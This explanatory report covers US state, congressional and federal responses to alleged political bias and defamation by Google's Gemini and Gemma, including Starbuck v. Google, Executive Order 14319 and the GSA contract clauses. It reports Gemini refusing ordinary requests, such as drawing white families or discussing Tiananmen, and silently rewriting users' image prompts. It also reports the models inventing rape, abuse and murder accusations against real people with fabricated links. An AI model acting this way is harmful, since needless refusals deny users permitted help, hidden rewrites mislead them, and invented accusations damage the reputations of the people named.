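Google does not appear to have answered Bailey publicly. *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech*, by the free-speech group FIRE, notes that no lawsuit followed his letter to OpenAI. There is no sign of one against Google either. Bailey has since left office, and his successor, Catherine Hanaway, does not appear to have pursued the matter. She lists his announcement on her website under "OLD Bailey Press Releases".

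### Montana's earlier letter

Montana had already tried using consumer law against Gemini. On 28 February 2024, six days after Google paused Gemini's pictures of people, the state's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, sent the company 15 questions to answer by 29 March (Montana Attorney General, 2024). He asked why Gemini had refused to draw white families, which employees had made each design choice, and what Google had discussed with the Biden administration about AI.

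Knudsen's case was better than Bailey's because he quoted a promise from Google's published principles, that it would strive to offer "high-quality and accurate information". Some of Gemini's pictures, such as those of female popes, were plainly inaccurate. Google warned users that Gemini could make mistakes, but Knudsen replied that such a warning does not tell consumers that a company has designed its product to be inaccurate for political reasons.

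He had much less evidence of such a design. He suspected the White House of influencing Gemini because its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights asked developers to check their systems' effects on a list of groups that left out white people and men. The blueprint came out in October 2022, but he wrote that the White House issued it after Vice President Kamala Harris met Google's chief executive in May 2023. He also complained that Gemini would not discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, and suggested that Google might be trying to satisfy Chinese censors. Google had already admitted that Gemini was too cautious, which would explain the refusal more simply. Montana's letter does not appear to have led to a lawsuit either.

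The federal government may yet adopt a similar approach. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the national ban on deceptive business practices. In July, PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) reported that the agency was seeking public comment on a proposed policy statement about AI systems' answers.

### Gemma's invented accusation

At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in late October 2025, Blackburn told Markham Erickson, Google's vice president for government affairs and public policy, that Gemma had fabricated news articles linking her and the conservative activist Robby Starbuck to child abuse. Starbuck had just sued Google over false statements about him, and his complaint led to hers. Erickson replied that hallucinations were a known issue and that the company was "working hard to mitigate them".

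Blackburn then wrote to Pichai about Gemma's answer to another question, "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?" According to *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* (2025), in which Blackburn's office reprints TechCrunch's account, Gemma answered that a state trooper had alleged during her 1987 campaign for the state senate that she had pressed him to get prescription drugs for her and that their relationship had involved "non-consensual acts". Gemma supplied links to news articles as proof.

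No such trooper or accusation existed, and Blackburn had run for the state senate in 1998. The links led to error pages and unrelated stories. She called the answer "an act of defamation" rather than a harmless hallucination. A hallucination can be defamatory, since the word describes how a falsehood arose and doesn't rule out harm to someone's reputation.

A language model produces text that is likely to follow its prompt, and details of a scandal are likely to follow a question about a politician and a rape accusation. If the model has learned little about the politician, it may invent a name, date or link. Small models such as Gemma can store fewer facts, so they are more prone to this.

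Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for building and trying out AI applications, and announced this on X on the night of Friday, 31 October. It said that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions there and that "we never intended this to be a consumer tool". Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) reported that developers could still use Gemma through its API, which lets their own software send requests to the model.

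Google's written reply did not satisfy Senator Marsha Blackburn. In *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire*, which her office published on 21 November 2025, she reported that the company had called such errors unavoidable in all large language models. She had put the same question to Gemini, which did not invent an accusation, and she concluded that the harm was "neither inevitable nor inherent to the technology". She also objected that removing Gemma from one website did nothing about the copies developers had already built into hundreds of applications. She told Google to shut its models down until it could control them.

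She was right about the copies. Google cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, or ensure that those copies are used with any safeguards it adds later. Her comparison with Gemini also suggests that the error was avoidable, although one good answer doesn't show that Gemini never produces similar falsehoods. But the comparison weakens her other charge, that Gemma's answer was part of "a broader pattern of bias against conservatives". A company that wanted to smear a Republican senator would hardly use a small model for developers and leave the falsehood out of its main chatbot.

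### How to tell bias from error

False accusations against two conservatives can't establish bias without some idea of how often Gemma produces them about other people. A fair test would ask Gemma the same question many times about politicians of both parties and count how often it generated a false accusation. The politicians would need to be about equally well known, because a model is more likely to produce false claims about someone obscure. The test would also have to leave out anyone who had faced a real accusation, or count them separately.

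Suppose researchers asked Gemma about 40 senators from each party, 25 times each. If it invented accusations in 30% of its answers about Republicans and 29% of those about Democrats, it would have a general problem with accuracy. Rates of 45% for Republicans and 15% for Democrats would be strong evidence of a political slant, as long as a few senators did not account for most of the difference. Even then, the slant might have come from the training text without anyone at Google intending it.

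In July 2025 the MRC, a critic of Google, ran a similar test. It asked seven chatbots, including Gemini, for a one-word answer on whether various leaders were good. According to NewsBusters' *Woke AI Fights Back*, the researchers changed only the name and title in each question, using presidents of both parties. But presidents differ in how good they were, so unequal answers need not mean bias. Counting invented crimes would be a cleaner test, because the correct number is zero for everyone.

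Google's AI has also allegedly invented crimes for people with no obvious political role. James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google, alleging that the AI summaries above its search results described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed in September 2026, and that Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. His claims remain unproven, but if they are true, Google's AI can produce this kind of falsehood about people who aren't conservative figures.

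### Starbuck v. Google

Starbuck, who is known for campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, filed his suit in Delaware on 22 October 2025 and asked for $15 million. His dispute with Google began in December 2023, when he found that Bard, Gemini's predecessor, had linked him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer and would argue for his execution. He complained on X, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 she told him she had tried to help without success and had resigned.

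PPC Land quotes a Google spokesman as saying the suit mostly concerned Bard hallucinations "that we addressed in 2023". But the 22 statements Starbuck is suing over all date from August to October 2025, according to the list in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). They include accusations of rape and child abuse, and claims that he was convicted of assault and that he shot a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of them is true.

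Four of the statements placed Starbuck at the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Meta's chatbot had made the same false claim, as Claims Journal (2026) notes, and Starbuck had sued Meta over it, then dropped the case. Because two rivals' models made the same mistake, a common cause such as similar training text is more likely than a plan at Google to harm him.

Google asked the court to dismiss the suit in November 2025. It argued that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to make them hallucinate, had not named anyone whom the statements misled, and had not shown damages or "actual malice" (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer’s AI defamation lawsuit*). A public figure who sues for defamation must prove actual malice, which means that the people responsible knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Google did not rely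 on Section 230 in its motion.

Starbuck's evidence of malice included text that he alleges Google's AI generated. He says the text included an admission of a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people with whom Google's executives disagree politically, and a claim that the AI had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google pointed out that he was asking the court to trust a system that, by his own account, constantly made things up.

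Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case on 24 July 2026. At that stage a Delaware court must accept a plaintiff's factual claims and ask only whether he could possibly win, so she would not rule out that the AI could examine its own programming and had reported it accurately, "sensational as that theory may be". Calvert (2026) repeated her word "sensational" when discussing the theory in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*. Her ruling does not make the confession credible. A chatbot can invent an admission as easily as a criminal record, and it doesn't normally have access to its maker's motives or to a count of everyone who has received a false answer.

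The letters Starbuck sent to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025 may matter more, because all 22 statements came after them. If the letters identified the falsehoods and the responsible staff did nothing, he might be able to prove recklessness without showing a political motive. Google has a useful precedent in *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025, but there was no evidence in that case that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer would probably be false.

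Adams left these questions for discovery, when each side can demand the other's records and question witnesses. The court appears to have made no further ruling by early December 2026. To win, Starbuck will have to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard than the one he met in July.

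## The executive order against "woke AI" and what it asks of Google

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), the full text in the Federal Register, tells agencies to buy only large language models developed under two "Unbiased AI Principles". The order uses the federal government's buying power as one of Google's customers, whereas Missouri's attorney general and Senator Blackburn could do little more than ask the company for answers.

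### What the order requires

Trump blames false answers on developers who put ideology ahead of accuracy. He singles out "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), a broad name for efforts to include groups that institutions have often left out, and calls it "an existential threat to reliable AI". He defines DEI to include suppressing facts about race or sex, manipulating which races and sexes appear in a model's output, discriminating, and using concepts such as critical race theory, "transgenderism" and unconscious bias. This definition makes some accurate answers suspect as well as inaccurate ones, because a model can describe research on unconscious bias without stating anything false.

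The order names no company and cites no systematic test of any model, but it gives three examples. One "major AI model" changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, which matches the images Gemini produced in February 2024. Another refused to make pictures celebrating white people's achievements but made such pictures for other races' achievements. A third produced an answer that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

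The first principle, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's output unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

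The exception for disclosed judgments is a large one. Neil Chilson, a Republican and former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, told the Associated Press that the order "doesn't even prohibit an ideological agenda" as long as the company discloses it, an approach he called "pretty light touch" (*Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government*, MarketBeat, 2025). The rule against encoding judgments also helps developers by covering only what they do "intentionally". If Gemini picked up a left lean from its training text and nobody at Google wanted it, Google would not have broken that rule. But the model might still fail the requirement to be neutral, and the order does not settle which rule prevails.

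The order governs only what federal agencies buy, so it does not restrict the version of Gemini that Google offers the public. Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate how privately sold models work. The order also gives private critics, such as the Media Research Center, no right to sue Google over a biased answer.

A vendor that breaks the contract terms gets a reasonable period to fix the problem. If it doesn't, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for the cost of taking the model out of use. The order sets no fine and does not bar the vendor from later contracts.

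### The budget office's guidance

Trump gave the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies spend and operate, 120 days to explain how to apply the principles. Its director, Russell Vought, issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), three weeks late, on 11 December. The memo required agencies to include terms on the principles in every new order for a language model. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report answers that break the principles. They should amend existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before using an option to extend them. The memo expires after two years unless the office renews it.

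National security systems are exempt, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply the principles there too. Agencies also do not have to apply the full requirements to models they get under a free, open-source licence, or to AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration.

In his memo, Vought asked vendors for documents but did not require any model to take a particular test or reach a particular score. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for subjecting existing contracts to weak scrutiny. A company can choose a test on which its model does well. But an official test would also have problems, since Gemini looks balanced when it can write freely and well to the left when it can only agree or disagree with the statements in a questionnaire.

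### What Google would have to document

Suppose an agency wanted Gemini to answer the public's questions about government benefits. It would have to request four things from Google:

- the acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with Gemini
- a model, system or data card, which summarises how Google trained Gemini, what risks it found and how the model scored on benchmarks
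- tutorials or guides for the people who will use it
- a way to report answers that break the principles, which could be an ordinary email inbox

A large AI company would normally have most of this already. But because the public would be using the chatbot, the agency might decide it needed more. It could ask for Gemini's system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before the user's words), especially any instructions on questions where information is incomplete or open to interpretation. It could also ask which answers Google's safety filters block, what training took place outside the United States, and what Google had changed to satisfy foreign regulators.

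The agency could also request the results of Google's own bias tests and an explanation of its methods. Vought gives paired prompts as an example of a method. A tester might ask Gemini to argue for stricter gun laws, then for looser ones, and compare how readily it complied and how thorough each answer was. If the agency bought Gemini through another company, that company would have to disclose any filters or instructions it had added. Agencies should not normally demand the model's weights.

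Such requests might have exposed the problem of February 2024, when Gemini was rewriting people's picture requests without showing them the changes. An agency that saw the instructions for this could have asked how they would affect a request for a German soldier in 1943. But the order's requirements apply automatically only to language models. For image generators, agencies need only draw on Vought's guidance "where practicable", even though false images are Trump's first example. Documents are also less useful against a slant that comes from the training text, because nobody wrote that slant down as an instruction.

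### From guidance to contract terms

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for other agencies, published a draft contract clause in March 2026. The clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), repeated the order's ban on intentionally encoding ideological judgments but dropped the exception for judgments that users request or can see, so the disclosure that Chilson relied on would not have protected a company. GSA also reserved the right to run its own bias tests and keep the methods secret.

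In June GSA tightened the draft further. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the March version called for contractors to make "commercial efforts" to follow the principles, while the June version required them to ensure that the AI complied.

GSA received more than 75 comments on that draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026), published on the trade site FedScoop. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. A coalition of contractors objected that companies running someone else's model cannot "guarantee model neutrality". The privacy organisation EPIC (2026) and three allies asked GSA to remove the principles because they were ill-defined.

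GSA gave most of the critics some of what they wanted. Its final clause, issued at the end of September and mandatory for new contracts from 19 October, hardly mentions the principles. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). These requirements are close to the truth-seeking principle, but the ban on encoding ideological judgments is gone. A contractor that loses an order will owe at most 25% of the order's value for decommissioning. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that the clause covers chatbots, AI agents and office software in which a language model is a material feature.

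Officials still kept considerable discretion. They may test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. Contractors have seven days to report any change that materially increases bias. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant, and worried that officials could use it to reject vendors over content they disliked. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University whose reaction gave the article its title, thought the changes reflected "how unworkable this requirement is". But the executive order still binds agencies, and contractors must still supply documents about the principles on request.

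Other departments have written their own rules. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) told its contracting officers to apply Vought's memo wherever AI is a predominant function of what they are buying. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further than the memo required, since the memo exempts national security systems. R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes his January order for benchmarks of "model objectivity as a primary procurement criterion" within 90 days. *Tech leader* also asks what objectivity would mean when a model is assessing an adversary's intentions, which a test of political slant would not answer. Defense One (2026) reported that Hegseth's strategy included a project to give the department's staff access to Google's Gemini, as well as Grok, on secure systems.

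No agency appears to have refused or dropped a model for failing the neutrality requirement. The closest case is Anthropic's. In early 2026 the government told agencies to stop using the company's models, which Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls a "very public breakup", but the dispute was over Anthropic's limits on how customers could use them. By September the company had either kept or regained a GSA deal, which Will's *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (2026) says was extended to 31 October.

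### Google's silence and its sales

The day after Trump signed the order, the Associated Press asked the main AI companies for comment. Google, Anthropic, Meta and Palantir did not reply. OpenAI said its work to make ChatGPT objective already fitted the order. Google does not appear to have explained publicly since then how Gemini meets the order's principles. In July 2026 it joined more than 230 companies in a letter that Nvidia cited to GSA, but the letter defended open-weight models, such as Gemma, and was not about political neutrality.

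Under a deal with GSA, an agency pays Google $0.47 for a year of Gemini for Government. Will (2026), in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*, reported in November that the offer would run until 28 February 2027, and that Google refused to comment. If GSA's new clause applied to an order for Gemini alone, Google would owe at most about 12 cents in decommissioning costs, too little to deter it. Losing access to federal customers would cost it far more, because a cheap chatbot can lead agencies to buy Google's other services.

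Google already has many such customers. *Google launches Gemini for government services as new 'agentic solution'* (Will, 2026) reports that the head of Google's public-sector business told a company conference in October that the Defense Department was using Gemini across its operations. The Department of Health and Human Services uses it too. Gemini also helps run America.gov, a new public website that Google hopes will help more than 100 million people use government services. Vought suggested that agencies might want the fuller set of documents for a site like that. No agency appears to have published what Google supplied.

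Google could point to the Washington Post's test, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most balanced answers. The company has probably stayed silent about the order for commercial reasons. Praising it could suggest that Gemini had needed correcting, while attacking it could offend the government, which is a customer.

### How far the arguments reach

The best argument for the order is that a buyer may choose its tools. An agency that uses Gemini to summarise public comments on a regulation can reasonably insist on an accurate summary without added opinions. Chilson also rejects comparisons with China, which audits models and requires them to filter out banned subjects. Trump's order does not require a model to give or withhold any particular answer.

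But the order is not politically neutral, since it names DEI as a dogma but no dogma of the right. David Sacks, then Trump's chief AI adviser, credited the conservative activist Christopher Rufo with helping to define "woke". Rufo's involvement gives vendors a fair idea of which errors the administration will look for, though it doesn't make the accuracy requirement wrong.

Supporters of the order also disagree with researchers about intent. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, an adviser to Trump, called Gemini's false images "100% intentional". Google deliberately tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but that is not evidence that it intended false images such as a Black George Washington. Michigan Public (2025) reported that AI scholars see no proof that the makers of any major chatbot designed it to give liberal answers and censor conservative ones.

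Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Pichai on the day of the signing and urged him to fight the order. Senator Markey's office (2025) published the letter with near-identical ones to the heads of Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others. Markey called the accusation of bias "factually baseless", which goes too far. Systematic tests have found a left lean in most chatbots, though not much of one in recent versions of Gemini. He also accused Republicans of a double standard, because no committee investigated after Grok wrote that xAI "tried to train me to appeal to the right". Grok's statement is weak evidence, just like the AI confession in Starbuck's lawsuit, but Markey is right that Republicans showed little interest in following it up.

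His main argument was that the government was violating the First Amendment by using its contracts to press companies into "certain political viewpoints". In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that the government may set conditions that define what it is paying for, but may not use its money to control what the recipient says outside the funded programme. Under that rule, the government should be able to require that the version of Gemini sold to agencies answer federal employees accurately, but it probably could not cancel Google's contract because the public version ranked Trump last.

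The order tells agencies to buy only models "developed in accordance with" the principles. Because a company may train one model and sell it to everyone, a condition on how Google develops Gemini could also change the version the public uses. Several critics fear this effect. Route Fifty's *Trump's order to remove 'woke' AI from government may have 'downstream impacts'* (2025) reported warnings of a chilling effect on speech. Jim Secreto, a former Biden administration official, told the Associated Press that companies would censor themselves "to stay in the government's good graces". Ryan Hauser of the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, made a similar complaint. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* calls the policy "coerced ideological compliance" and argues that it goes beyond jawboning, or informal government pressure, because a company's access to contracts depends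 on it. Jordan's staff had considered the Biden White House's voluntary commitments coercive, although access to contracts did not depend on them.

Neil Sahota, a technologist at IBM, suggested to NPR that companies might offer the government separate "anti-woke" chatbots. This would not necessarily require training a new model, because in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, a single instruction to be neutral made answers seem less slanted. Google could add such an instruction to the government's version of Gemini without changing the public one.

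There is little sign so far that the order has moved public chatbots to the right. Gemini gave balanced answers in the Post's test a year after Trump signed the order, but the model that leaned furthest left came from OpenAI, which sells to the same agencies. Procurement pressure may take longer to have an effect, or it may affect answers about Trump that the test did not cover.

No company has taken up Markey's call to fight the order, and nobody appears to have challenged it in court as of early December 2026. A vendor that lost a contract over its model's alleged political bias would be the natural plaintiff, but there does not seem to be one yet.
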